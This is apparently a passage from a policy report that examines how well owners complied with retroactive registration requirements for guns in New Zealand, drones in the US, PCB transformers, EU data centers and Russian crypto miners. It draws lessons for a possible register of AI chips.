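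Administering the buyback cost up to $35 million, nearly twice the $18 million budgeted. The police had set the budget quickly, by taking the cost of Australia's buyback after a 1996 mass shooting and scaling it down to New Zealand's population. They did not yet know what the technology would cost. By the end of 2019 they had spent $9.4 million on computing and $7.5 million on consultants and other professional services. The $35 million excludes the time of officers who worked at collection events during their normal shifts, because nobody recorded those hours separately.

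Compensation and administration together come to about $2,500 for each of the 61,332 guns, though some of the money paid for magazines and parts. The Auditor-General, John Ryan, thought the police had managed the scheme well. But he could not tell whether it was worth the money, because nobody knew how many banned guns were left. He recommended that the police try to find out.

### The registry opened in 2023

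In September 2019, while the buyback was still running, the government introduced a second bill that proposed a register of all guns. The registry opened on June 24, 2023. License holders had up to five years to register for free the guns they already owned, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Government releases regulations for the first comprehensive Digital Firearms Registry*.

Certain events bring the deadline forward. Anyone who buys a gun has 30 days to register it, along with every other gun they have. The rule therefore uses new sales to bring guns bought years earlier into the registry. It also spreads out applications, so the registry does not have to process them all at once, as California and Canada tried to do. But an owner who dislikes the registry can put off registering by not buying another gun.

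Everyone else with an individual license has until June 24, 2028, to register their guns or declare that they have none, according to guidance from the Firearms Safety Authority, which ran the registry until September 2026. Requiring a declaration from people without guns makes a failure to respond much easier to interpret. When a New Yorker sent in no form in 2014, the state could not tell whether that person was ignoring the law or owned nothing that it covered. A New Zealand license holder who sends in nothing by the deadline will have broken the rules whether or not they own guns, and the regulator has their name and address.

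#### Progress so far

About 10,000 people registered in the first three months, according to Scoop's *10,000th Person Signs Up To The Firearms Registry*. The January 2024 figures below are from RNZ's *100,000 guns put on Firearms Registry* (2024), and the June 2026 figures are from New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026). The latest count is in the Firearms Safety Authority's *Firearms Public Dashboard* (2026).

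| Date | Guns registered | License holders registered | Share of license holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 47,162 | 10,044 | 4% |
| January 2024 | over 100,000 | roughly 23,000 | close to 10% |
| June 22, 2026 | 683,435 | 138,115 | 63% |
| August 31, 2026 | 715,982 | 153,311 | 70% |

These percentages have a much more reliable denominator than any in the buyback, because the regulator has a list of everyone with a license. But they count people rather than guns, so a license holder who registers three guns and leaves out a fourth counts as registered. They also exclude people who own guns without a license.

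The registry looks on course to meet its deadline. At the end of August, about 65,000 license holders had yet to register, with almost 22 months to go. Registering them all in time would take about 3,000 registrations a month, and the average since the registry opened has been about 4,000. But the pace may slow, because the rule about purchases has probably already made the most frequent buyers register. Many of the remaining license holders presumably haven't bought a gun since mid-2023, and some may be waiting to see whether the law changes. As with Canada's buyback, the compliance rate can't be calculated until the deadline passes.

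The police also expected the register to hold about 1.1 million guns by the deadline, assuming that the remaining license holders own about five guns each, the average among those who have already registered. Between the June and August counts, however, the register gained about 15,000 people and only 33,000 guns, or roughly two per person. Either the new registrants own few guns, or the two publications count license holders differently. If the remaining 65,000 people have two guns each, the register will reach only about 850,000.

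The final total could also help settle the argument about the buyback. A register of 1.1 million guns would roughly match the total the police assumed in 2019. A register of 850,000 would suggest that the police had assumed too many, even allowing for guns destroyed since then and guns that businesses and unlicensed people hold. In that case, the police probably also overestimated the number of banned rifles, which would mean that compliance with the buyback was better than their high estimates imply. The assumption that there were two rifles for every shotgun looks fairly accurate so far, since 66 percent of the guns registered by June 2026 were rifles and 27 percent were shotguns.

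The register can't directly count the banned guns that owners kept, because anyone who registered one without an endorsement would be confessing to a crime. The 2026 Arms Bill would let these owners keep certain banned guns lawfully if they permanently deactivated them or converted them into standard ones, according to the Justice Select Committee's *Arms Bill Select Committee Report*. If many owners do this, the number of guns deactivated or converted would be the first real evidence of how many the buyback missed.

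#### Distrust and the 2026 law

Many gun owners do not trust the police with a list of their guns. The Council of Licensed Firearms Owners, which opposes the registry, asked owners to rate their trust in the police to keep registry data secure, and the average was 1.3 out of 10, according to Scoop's *Firearm Registry Is An "Expensive Illusion" Of Safety*. Owners who answer the council's surveys may be more suspicious than most. But the police had 492 privacy breaches in the year to July 2024, up from 281 the year before, and the council says many involved the registry.

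The buyback also had a data breach. On December 2, 2019, less than three weeks before the deadline, a software supplier made a change that the police had not authorized. It let a gun dealer open the records of 436 people, including the bank details and license numbers of some of them. The police closed the online system to the public and took details by telephone and at the collection events instead. People kept bringing in their guns, though the breach could have put off some owners who had waited until the last weeks.

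The government elected after these changes was more sympathetic to owners. Nicole McKee, the minister responsible for gun law, began a review of the registry, citing concerns that it did nothing about criminals and that owners found it hard to use (Inside Government, *Firearms Registry review begins*). She later said the 2019 and 2020 laws had treated license holders "as villains" (New Zealand Government, *Licenced firearm owners heard with improvements to Arms Bill*, 2026).

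Parliament nevertheless kept the registry when it passed the Arms Act 2026 in July. Most of the Act took effect on September 23. It replaced the 1983 Act but left the 2028 deadline for individuals unchanged. It gave businesses and museums an extra year, until June 2029, so that the regulator could first build a simpler computer system. It also stops the regulator from adding information to the registry that the regulations do not require, according to the New Zealand Government's *Better firearm laws locked and loaded* (2026).

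The biggest change was to move gun regulation from the police to a new agency, Firearms Safety and Education New Zealand. In the New Zealand Government's *New firearms system takes effect* (2026), McKee argued that people are more likely to comply and report problems when they trust their regulator. That seems plausible, but about 70 percent of license holders had already registered under the old arrangement, whatever they thought of it. The separation is also incomplete, because although the new agency's chief executive reports to a minister, the police still host the agency and provide its IT and human-resources support. The change may therefore do little to reassure owners who worry about where the data is kept.

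Breaking the registry's rules can already lead to criminal charges, as a police officer told RNZ (2026). The new law also lets the regulator issue infringement notices for minor breaches, a milder penalty that it might use more readily. The Firearms Safety Authority expected the notices to be 12 to 18 months away, so they could start only a few months before the deadline for individual owners.

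## Drone registration by the US Federal Aviation Administration

In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, ordered hobbyists to register the drones they were already flying. This was a much smaller burden on owners than New Zealand's buyback or the American gun registers, because registering took about five minutes and cost $5, and nobody was threatening to take the drones away. By three days before the deadline, about 342,000 owners had registered. In 2020 an outside panel's figures implied that around nine-tenths of the country's drones were registered, but the panel relied on guesses by the FAA, and most of the registrations it counted came after the first deadline.

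### The 2015 rule

The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) covered drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds and flown outdoors. Hobbyists registered themselves once for $5 and put the same number on every drone they had, so the number of hobbyist registrations is a count of people rather than drones. Commercial operators had to register each drone separately and pay $5 for each.

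Hobbyists who had flown a drone before December 21, 2015, had until February 19, 2016, to register. Anyone who got a drone later had to register before its first outdoor flight. Registration was required to fly a drone but not to own one, so owners who never flew their drones did not have to register.

The FAA wrote the rule in about three months and skipped the usual public comment period, because it expected Americans to buy some 800,000 hobby drones in the last quarter of the year. Owners needed about half an hour to register each aircraft in its existing paper system, so the FAA built a registration website.

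Some people who wrote to the FAA beforehand doubted that registration would work. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, warned that retroactive compliance would be hard to enforce. Others recalled that the government had once required licenses for Citizens Band radios but dropped the requirement after the radios became popular. In its cost analysis, the FAA nevertheless assumed that every owner would register.

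On paper, an owner who failed to register could face a civil penalty of up to $27,500, or a criminal fine of up to $250,000 and three years in prison (Fortune, 2015). These penalties already existed for ordinary aircraft. A task force that advised the FAA pointed out that they were meant to deter drug traffickers and tax evaders from leaving their planes unregistered, and asked for a milder policy for drone owners who had made an honest mistake.

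### The first two months

The early counts come from Fortune, State Aviation Journal's *FAA Registered Nearly 300,000 UAS Owners During First 30 Days*, The Washington Times (2016) and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA)'s *Drone deadline arrives*.

| Date | Hobbyists registered |
|---|---|
| December 23, 2015 | about 45,000 |
| January 20, 2016 | nearly 300,000 |
| February 8, 2016 | over 325,000 |
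| February 16, 2016 | 342,000 |

The FAA refunded the $5 fee for the first 30 days "to encourage speedy compliance", according to an FAA press release. Roughly 10,000 people a day registered in that period, and fewer than 2,500 a day afterward. The refund may have persuaded some owners to register sooner, but the free period also included Christmas, when many people got their first drone. The counts show no rush before the deadline like the one in Connecticut, although they stop three days before it.

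The FAA assumed that a fifth of drones were too light to require registration and that the average hobbyist owned 1.5 drones. The table uses these assumptions to give rough estimates of how many owners should have registered, based on three different figures for the number of drones.

| Assumed drones | Basis | Owners who had to register | Rate, for 342,000 owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | FAA forecast of hobby sales in 2015 | 853,000 | 40% |
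| 1 million | Estimate of total sales that the FAA cited | 533,000 | 64% |
| 800,000 | FAA forecast for the last quarter of 2015 only | 427,000 | 80% |

One reason to count only the last quarter is that the FAA believed just one hobby drone in ten lasted into a second year. Many of the drones bought in early 2015 had presumably crashed or broken by the deadline. The figure of one million drones in the middle row is also uncertain. The FAA gave it as "more than 1 million", and AOPA noted that hard data was difficult to find.

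All of these rates combine retroactive compliance with compliance by new owners. The 342,000 include people who got a drone on Christmas Day and registered before flying it, and the FAA did not count them separately from people who had been flying for years. If new owners were more likely to register, perhaps because they came across the rule while learning to fly, the rate among existing owners was lower than the table suggests.

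### The lawsuit

On December 24, 2015, three days after the rule took effect, a hobbyist named John Taylor asked a federal appeals court to review it. A 2012 law said that the FAA could not make "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". Taylor's petition, *Taylor v FAA* (2015), argued that this protected hobby drones like his. Anticipating this argument, the FAA had maintained that federal law had always required owners to register every aircraft and that it had merely chosen not to apply this to hobbyists, so the website only gave them an easier way to meet an existing requirement.

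The Academy of Model Aeronautics, the main association of model-aircraft hobbyists, initially told its members to hold off on registering because of the legal challenges. It later publicly supported the requirement and emailed members a reminder three days before the deadline. AOPA noted that, "perhaps not coincidentally", the FAA had lifted a restriction that month that had grounded more than a dozen of the Academy's clubs near Washington.

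The court ruled for Taylor on May 19, 2017, and threw out the rule for hobbyists, though commercial operators still had to register. Hobbyists could then ask the FAA to delete their records and refund their $5. The nearly 300,000 who had registered in the first month had already received refunds. Congress restored the requirement in December 2017 through its annual defense bill.

The drone ruling came 15 months after the deadline for existing owners, whereas courts issued the first orders against the brace rule before its deadline. Drone owners also had much less to gain by waiting, because registering cost $5, took a few minutes and did not commit them to giving anything up. The lawsuit therefore probably deterred fewer people from registering than the brace cases did, apart from members who followed the Academy's early advice.

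### NAPA's estimate

In 2018 Congress told the Transportation Department to have the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) estimate compliance with the rule. NAPA, an independent nonprofit that advises government agencies, finished its report in May 2020, and the FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) includes it in full.

| Step | Number | Basis |
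|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists registered | 1,100,000 | FAA register |
| Hobby drones in use | 1,540,000 | FAA estimate that ownership was 40% higher than registration |
| Gap | 440,000 | Subtraction |
| Extra drones of registered hobbyists | 220,000 | FAA judgment that this was half the gap |
| Unregistered hobby drones | 110,000 to 220,000 | FAA judgment that this was a quarter to half the gap |
| Commercial drones | 400,000 | FAA register, assuming full compliance |
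| All drones | 1,940,000 | Hobby and commercial drones added together |

Between 6 and 11 percent of all drones were unregistered. Among hobby drones, between 86 and 93 percent complied with the law.

Only the two registration counts come from records. The FAA's forecasters based the 40 percent on market reports and consumer surveys. One of the surveys was the Academy of Model Aeronautics' survey of its own members, who are not typical drone owners. NAPA cited no data for how the FAA divided the gap. The lower estimate attributes half the gap to extra drones and a quarter to non-compliance, which leaves 110,000 drones unexplained.

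The next table shows how the result changes with the share of the gap due to non-compliance. The last row uses a newer FAA forecast, published as NAPA was finishing its work, in which ownership was 34 percent above registration.

| Ownership above registration | Share of gap that is non-compliance | Unregistered hobby drones | Hobby drones within the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 110,000 | 93% |
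| 40% | 50% | 220,000 | 86% |
| 40% | 75% | 330,000 | 79% |
| 40% | 100% | 440,000 | 71% |
| 34% | 25% to 50% | 94,000 to 187,000 | 87% to 94% |

The result depends heavily on how many drones the average registered hobbyist owns. Attributing 220,000 extra drones to 1.1 million people implies an average of 1.2 each. If the average were 1.4, registered hobbyists would own all 1.54 million drones and there would be no non-compliance. The FAA had assumed 1.5 in 2015, but at that average registered hobbyists would own more drones than it now thought existed. Hobbyists did not have to list individual drones when they registered, so the register could not be used to check which average was right.

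Two other problems push the estimate in opposite directions. NAPA warned that its sources did not sort drones by the FAA's weight limits. If a fifth of the 1.54 million were too light to need registration, as the FAA had assumed in 2015, the gap would shrink from 440,000 to about 130,000. But the register may also have included many people who had stopped flying, which would make compliance look better than it was. The FAA had assumed that a fifth of hobbyists would give up each year. At that rate, only about 120,000 of the first 300,000 people to register would still have been flying four years later.

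NAPA also confused the number of drones with the number of people. It calculated that 110,000 to 220,000 drones were unregistered, but its conclusion describes the same numbers as "recreational users". At 1.5 drones per person, that many drones would belong to about 73,000 to 147,000 people.

#### Commercial drones

The FAA assumed that commercial operators had registered all their drones. NAPA doubted this, because about 400,000 commercial drones were on the register in 2020 and the FAA had estimated that "more than 600,000" were sold in 2016 alone. If 600,000 commercial drones had been in use, a third of them would have been unregistered, and the unregistered share of all drones would have risen to between 14 and 20 percent.

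The 600,000, however, is a forecast for 2016 from the FAA's rule of December 2015, not a count of actual sales. According to a footnote, the FAA assumed a "largely unconstrained operating environment", although most commercial operators still needed individual permission to fly until mid-2016. In the same forecast, the FAA expected commercial sales to reach millions a year by 2020. It also assumed that a commercial drone lasted about a year on average, so most of those sold in 2016 would no longer have been flying when NAPA compared the numbers.

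That removes NAPA's main evidence against full commercial compliance, but there was never much evidence for full compliance either. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) found that some approved commercial operators had broken the conditions of their approval, for instance by flying without the required pilot's license. Some of the businesses that ignored those rules probably ignored registration too.

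#### New owners and existing ones

NAPA's estimate is mostly about people who registered after the first deadline. Even if all 342,000 early registrants had owned drones beforehand and were still on the register, they would have made up only 31 percent of the hobbyists registered by 2020. Total registrations, including commercial drones, had passed 500,000 by December 2016, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General, and reached about 1.56 million in March 2020. Some of the later registrants may have been existing owners who were late. But most drones did not last long, so nearly everybody still flying in 2020 must have bought a drone after the rule took effect. A rate of 86 to 93 percent may be about right for hobby drones in 2020, but we can't infer from it what share of existing owners complied in early 2016.

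### Why NAPA thought compliance was too low

No FAA office was responsible for tracking compliance. The FAA reported registrations to its executives every week but did not regularly estimate how many owners had not registered. It told Congress in 2021 that each registration was "an act of compliance", but counting registrations does not show what share of owners complied. It also said that publishing compliance trends was a long-term goal, and that tracking them before its new identification system was running would be counterproductive.

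Many people were not told about the rule when they bought a drone. NAPA found that online listings often failed to mention it, and that some sites linked to general flying advice instead of to the FAA. Few manufacturers put a notice on or in the box, and some explained that they sold the same package in countries with different rules. Federal law required manufacturers to supply a safety statement with each drone. The FAA had written one for them to use but had not enforced the requirement.

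The FAA once considered having retailers register each buyer at the point of sale. Manufacturers and retailers objected that this would be too onerous, and the manufacturers promised to support registration in other ways. A point-of-sale system would have given the FAA a third-party record of new drones, but it would not have covered drones that people already owned.

Owners who did know about the rule had little reason to fear punishment. From October 2014 to the end of 2019, the FAA conducted 740 drone investigations, which led to 609 counseling sessions and 67 civil penalties. These figures cover violations of all the drone rules, so the FAA must have fined even fewer people for failing to register. It generally counseled anyone it found flying an unregistered drone, and sought fines in high-profile cases, such as when a drone interfered with other aircraft.

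The FAA usually could not find a drone's operator. In 2018 it recorded 2,428 drone events, most of them unconfirmed, and got information about the operator in 77. A registration number on a small drone is unreadable from the ground, and until February 2019 owners could put it inside the battery compartment, so the number was mainly useful after a crash. Truck registration is easier to enforce because officials can check the register when trucks pull into highway weigh stations.

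Police could have helped, but many may not have known how. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 11 law-enforcement groups for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019). Nine thought officers might not know how to respond to a drone incident or what to tell the FAA. Local police also had no direct access to the register, so they had to call one of 13 FAA agents nationwide, who had other cases too, including drug smuggling.

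### The software lock

NAPA proposed that the FAA explore requiring manufacturers to install a software lock. A new drone would not fly until its owner indicated that they had registered it and passed a safety test. Some manufacturers already had the technology to do this and used it to ask owners whether they knew about the registration requirement.

This would have made owners aware of the registration requirement, because nobody could fly without seeing the question. It would have done less to prevent deliberate evasion. NAPA's wording required only that the owner "indicates" that the drone is registered, so anyone willing to lie could still take off.

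The drone company Delair-Tech had suggested a stricter version in 2015, in a comment that the FAA summarized in its rule. The drone's control software would detect that the drone was unregistered and ask for the owner's contact details. It would send these to the national register, which would text the owner a code. Once the owner entered the code, the register would issue a registration number, and the software would program that number into the drone, which could then fly. The owner could still give a false name, but would need a working telephone number and could not simply skip registration.

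The FAA rejected NAPA's proposal in 2021. It said it could not require locks without new regulations and had not decided whether to propose any. Manufacturers were free to adopt locks voluntarily. The first point is correct but does not really answer NAPA, which had asked the FAA only to explore a requirement. The FAA did not argue that locks would fail, cost too much or ground legitimate flights, so its reply gives little guidance to anyone considering similar locks for other equipment, such as AI chips.

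Either kind of lock would have worked mainly on new drones. A manufacturer might be able to add one to an existing drone through a software update, but the owner could refuse the update, and people who built their own drones would not be affected. In 2015, a lock on new drones would not have reached the owners who faced the February deadline, but because hobby drones wear out quickly, it could have covered most drones in use within a few years.

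### Remote ID

The FAA chose a different technical fix, publishing a rule in January 2021 that requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location by a radio signal such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The system is called Remote ID, and the FAA describes it as a digital license plate. According to GAO's *Drones* (2024), owners can comply by flying a drone with Remote ID built in, attaching a broadcast module to an older drone, or flying without Remote ID at FAA-approved sites. The drone's registration must also include the serial number of the built-in system or the module, so that someone who picks up the signal can trace it to an owner.

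By January 2021 there had been more than two million registrations. GAO reports FAA estimates that 1.69 million hobby drones and 727,000 commercial ones were in use at the end of 2022. The FAA based these estimates on registration data, so they can't serve as an independent count of drones against which to measure compliance. Alpers similarly based an estimate of Canada's guns on the country's register.

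#### Retrofitting older drones

The module requirement is a retroactive mandate, since it makes people add equipment to drones they already own. In December 2025 the aviation lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht did a rough check of compliance, published on his website, Rupprecht Law. He compared the serial numbers of 7,459 registered drones from four manufacturers with the codes that the FAA lists for approved Remote ID equipment. The serial numbers of 4,630 drones (62 percent) did not match a built-in system from the manufacturer, so their owners should have listed a module, but only 18 had done so.

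Some of the 62 percent of drones may be broadcasting Remote ID properly, under a serial number that is missing from the register. Rupprecht thinks many owners don't understand the rule, assume the manufacturer has dealt with it, and register the airframe's serial number by mistake. The sample is also unusual, because Rupprecht chose manufacturers whose drones came up often in the firm's work, and one of them had no approved Remote ID system. The check covered only the FAA's traditional aircraft register, not the website that most owners of small drones use.

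Even so, most of these registered owners' entries seem to lack the serial number that would connect a broadcast to a name. An estimate like NAPA's would count all of these owners as compliant. Rupprecht suggests that the FAA check serial numbers before it accepts a registration, and refuse to approve models for certain commercial work until the manufacturer has built in Remote ID. Either step would shift some of the burden away from owners, who appear to be handling it badly.

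#### Comparing drones in flight with the register

Police have been slow to use Remote ID. The state, local and tribal agencies that GAO interviewed for its 2024 report knew little about it. GAO's later updates say that by January 2026 the FAA had built a tool that lets authorized users look up a drone's registration, and that in March it showed police at a conference how to see registration data for drones flying nearby. The Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish a related app by August 2025, but GAO was still waiting for an update on it in 2026.

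Remote ID could eventually supply the measurement that NAPA lacked. A researcher with a receiver near a popular flying spot could record the serial numbers of passing drones and ask the FAA what share of them were registered. This would avoid relying on surveys and guesses about how many drones each person has. The FAA said in 2021 that it would decide how to report compliance trends once the system was in place. But a receiver detects only drones that are broadcasting, and owners who ignore registration may well ignore Remote ID too. The researcher would need radar or another detector to count the other drones, and still could not identify their owners.

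## Registers of equipment that companies already owned

Individuals own most guns and hobby drones, whereas companies own most AI chips. There is little good evidence on whether companies are more likely than individuals to register what they own. They might seem more likely to, because they keep accounts, have known addresses, and often pay someone to deal with regulators. The United States ordered owners to register toxic electrical transformers in 1998 but seems never to have published an estimate of how many existed. The European Union received reports from about a third of the estimated number of data centers there. Russian officials said about 30 percent of cryptocurrency miners had registered, but did not explain how they counted the rest.

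### PCB transformers in the United States

Polychlorinated biphenyls, or PCBs, are toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used as insulating fluid in transformers. American production of PCBs ended in the late 1970s, but regulators let owners keep using transformers that contained them. A small and shrinking number of these transformers were still in service decades later, according to EPRI Journal (2017), a magazine from the electricity industry's research institute.

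The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its registration rule for polychlorinated biphenyl (PCB) transformers on June 29, 1998, and set a deadline of December 28. NCASI's *Disposal of Polychlorinated Biphenyls; New (Imminent) Deadline for Registering PCB Transformers* (1998) alerted companies to the short notice. The rule covered transformers in use or stored for possible reuse. Owners could send in a form or the same details on company stationery. It was illegal to keep using a PCB transformer that its owner had not registered.

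The EPA's register records how many transformers each owner reported and how many remain, but there appears to be no national estimate of the stock, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate. Local fire departments' lists were one possible source for an estimate, because earlier rules had required facilities to register these transformers with them. The EPA dropped that requirement in 1998 to avoid duplicate reporting. Comparing those lists with the new register would have shown how many of the listed transformers were missing from the register, but not how many were missing from both.

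Some owners seem to have registered late. EPA's *PCB Transformer Database* (2019) includes three entries for a contractor's office at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, dated January and April 2006, more than seven years after the deadline. They list 15, 31 and 32 transformers, and could be separate batches or successive versions of one growing list. A military base was less likely than a small workshop to be unaware of the rule.

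A late entry doesn't necessarily mean that an owner ignored the law, because an owner can't tell what fluid is in a transformer by looking at it. The federal rules reprinted in J. J. Keller's *PCB concentration assumptions for use* let owners establish the PCB content of equipment by testing it, or from the manufacturer's label together with records of every fluid used to service it. EPRI Journal noted that servicing had contaminated some transformers originally filled with ordinary mineral oil with PCBs, usually at lower concentrations. A company could therefore have a complete inventory of its transformers and still not know which ones the law covered.

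The register is also a poor guide to who failed to register. The EPA's *PCB Transformer Database Headings and Definitions* (2019) says that past updates were inaccurate and that "not every PCB registration has been entered". If a transformer is missing from the table, its owner might have registered it correctly and the EPA might have failed to record it. According to the EPA's *Registering Transformers Containing Polychlorinated Biphenyls (PCBs)*, the agency still takes registrations only on paper and describes its table of recent registrations as the "best known" current status. An EPA paperwork filing says that the agency's regional offices get the registration data on request.

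### Data centers in the European Union

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive applies to data centers whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Operators, including those of sites already running, must report each site's location, size, energy and water use, and other details to a central European database. Like a 2023 US order that companies report large AI computing clusters, the directive covers whole sites rather than individual machines. The first reports were due on September 15, 2024, and later ones are due every May 15. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

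#### How many sites reported

By June 2025, operators had reported 770 data centers for the first round, or 35 percent of an estimated 2,199, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which outside consultants prepared. Both figures include data centers too small to have to report. Only 608 of the reporting sites were recorded as above the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold. The consultants found no source that divided Europe's data centers at that threshold, so they could not calculate the compliance rate.

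| Assumed stock | Basis | Sites reported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | Commercial directory's count in August 2026, all sizes | 770 | 28% |
| 2,199 | Consultants' estimate, all sizes | 770 | 35% |
| 1,737 | The same estimate, if 79% of sites are above the threshold | 608 | 35% |
| 1,100 | The same estimate, if half are | 608 | 55% |

The third row assumes that all data centers have the same mix of sizes as those that reported. If smaller sites were less likely to report, fewer than 79 percent of all sites are above the threshold and the true rate is higher. The rate could also be higher because some operators, especially in the Netherlands, left out their installed power and may have been above the threshold.

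The estimate of the stock could be too low, however. The consultants relied mainly on Data Center Map, a directory where operators voluntarily list themselves, and added figures from trade associations. Eunews (2026) reported that the same directory had almost 2,800 sites in the EU by August 2026. Some of the increase must be new construction, so the 28 percent in the first row probably understates compliance among the operators who had to report in 2024.

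The register's coverage of Europe's total capacity is even harder to establish. About 720 sites reported their installed power, which averaged 17 megawatts, implying a total of around 12 gigawatts. That is more than the roughly 10 gigawatts that Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives With New Energy Obligations* (2026) gives for the whole EU, but only about a quarter of the 50.5 gigawatts that Eunews gave.

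The 17-megawatt average is almost certainly wrong. The median site had 1.3 megawatts, and average annual energy use is equivalent to a constant draw of 2.3 megawatts. A few very large or mistaken entries could explain the difference. The consultants warned of outliers and possible confusion over units elsewhere in the data. A register can therefore have a fair number of entries and still not provide a reliable figure for their capacity.

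#### Differences between countries

| Member state | Estimated data centers | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Portugal | 87 | 4 | 5% |

Germany supplied 44 percent of the reports. Excluding it lowers the EU's share from 35 percent to 25 percent. Six countries had no usable reports: Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Estonia sent figures for three data centers, but gave them as ranges that the consultants could not use.

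The zeros look more like failures by governments than decisions by companies. Czechia had about 50 data centers, and it seems unlikely that every operator independently chose to ignore the law when half of those in France obeyed it. Ireland had trouble setting up a system to collect the data. No national government could give the consultants a full count of the data centers in its country, so officials had no complete list of operators to chase, unlike New Zealand's regulator, which has one for gun owners.

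Germany's higher rate may partly reflect better administration. According to the Uptime Institute (2024), which certifies data centers, only Germany and the Netherlands collected first-round reports through a national system. Germany also requires reports from sites above 300 kilowatts, including some that the EU rule leaves out, so its higher count doesn't necessarily mean that its larger operators comply more. But 262 of its reporting sites were above the EU threshold of 500 kilowatts. That is 57 percent of all the data centers Germany is estimated to have, and the share would be higher if some of those were too small to be covered.

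Fear of further regulation doesn't explain the pattern well. Germany had already set limits, starting in 2027, on the energy existing data centers may use for cooling and other overheads. German operators therefore had more reason than most to worry about reporting an inefficient site, yet they reported the most.

#### Why operators did not report

Companies that did not report faced little pressure. The Green Web Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for an internet free of fossil fuels, wrote in *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for not reporting. The system was also new, and some operators sent their data late or had trouble uploading information about many sites at once. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reported that many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data.

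The Commission's consultants put some of the blame on colocation, in which a data center rents space and power to other companies that bring their own servers. The operator may not know what those servers are doing, and its contracts may forbid it to share what it does know. This is a good reason for leaving some fields blank but a weaker one for not reporting at all, since the operator knows where the building is and how much electricity it buys. About 97 percent of the sites that reported gave their total energy use. Having tenants may have discouraged some operators from reporting. In a breakdown for Germany that leaves many sites unclassified, about half of colocation sites had reported, compared with 60 percent of companies' own data centers.

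Tenants would matter more to a chip register, because a colocation operator can report the size of its building, but the tenant owns the servers and knows which chips are in them. A government that wanted to count chips would have to require the tenant to register them or make the operator collect the information.

#### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

The Netherlands published reports for 104 data centers in the 2025 round, up from 80 a year earlier, according to the Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025). Estimates of the country's total range from 184 (the Dutch trade association) to 289 (the directory Cloudscene), so between 36 and 57 percent reported, compared with between 28 and 43 percent the year before. Requiring reports every year may help, because a company that missed the first deadline can report in the next round.

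The reports were less complete than the count suggests, since 27 percent of the Dutch sites left out their total energy use, the amount used by computing equipment, or both. The Netherlands had published its data more openly than any other member state, and the Uptime Institute concluded in *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) that confidentiality concerns had compromised the whole second round of reporting.

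The Commission has been more protective of operators and withholds figures on individual sites. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, is challenging this before an international committee, as it explained in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026). Secrecy may reassure companies, but it also prevents outsiders from checking which large data centers are missing from the register.

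A third round was due in May 2026. At a meeting in December 2025, officials and companies were still discussing data gaps and how to protect commercial information, according to the trade association EUDCA (2025). No compliance rate appears to have been published for that round, or for the EU as a whole in 2025.

EU data center reporting may lead to restrictions, as gun owners often fear registration will. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a scheme to rate data centers for efficiency. It plans to propose minimum performance standards in 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Operators knew from the start that the reports were meant to inform policy, but a company with an inefficient data center now has a more definite reason to leave figures out.

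### Cryptocurrency miners in Russia

Many cryptocurrency miners, who run specialized computers to earn digital coins, were already operating in Russia when the government regulated mining in November 2024. Companies and sole proprietors now have to register with the Federal Tax Service. Individuals can mine without registering if they stay within a limit on electricity use, according to crypto.news' *Russia launches national crypto mining registry to crack down on illegal operations* (2025).

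In 2025 the Russian government added a register of the crypto mining machines themselves. The energy ministry, the tax service and the digital ministry built it to track miners' electricity use and help enforce taxes and regional mining bans, according to The Block's *Russia rolls out crypto mining equipment registry amid crackdown on illegal miners* (2025). Officials first deployed it in regions with a lot of mining. It is the closest existing case to a register of AI chips, since both cover valuable processors that use a lot of power and that companies run in large numbers. The available figures don't include the number of machines registered, so the rates below are for miners.

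#### The 30 percent figure

In June 2025 Ivan Chebeskov, a Russian deputy finance minister, said that "only 30% of all miners" had joined the tax service's register, according to crypto.news' *Only 30% of Russian crypto miners registered, says Finance Ministry*. Ultramining's *30% of Russian Miners Registered Officially* (2025) reported that he gave roughly the same figure in October. Early in 2026 the tax service reported over 5,500 registered miners, and CryptoRank's *More than 5,500 new miners register crypto operations with Russia’s tax service* put the unregistered share at about two-thirds.

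These reports do not explain how anyone counted the unregistered miners. MEXC's *Over 5,500 crypto miners come out of the shadow economy* (2026) divides the 5,500 into 1,500 companies and sole proprietors and 4,000 private citizens who were declaring their coins. If the 5,500 are 30 percent of all miners, Russia has about 18,000 miners. If the 30 percent refers only to businesses, which have to register, the 1,500 imply a total of about 5,000 mining businesses. Private citizens within the electricity limit do not have to register, so a percentage that includes them in the numerator or denominator is a poor measure of compliance.

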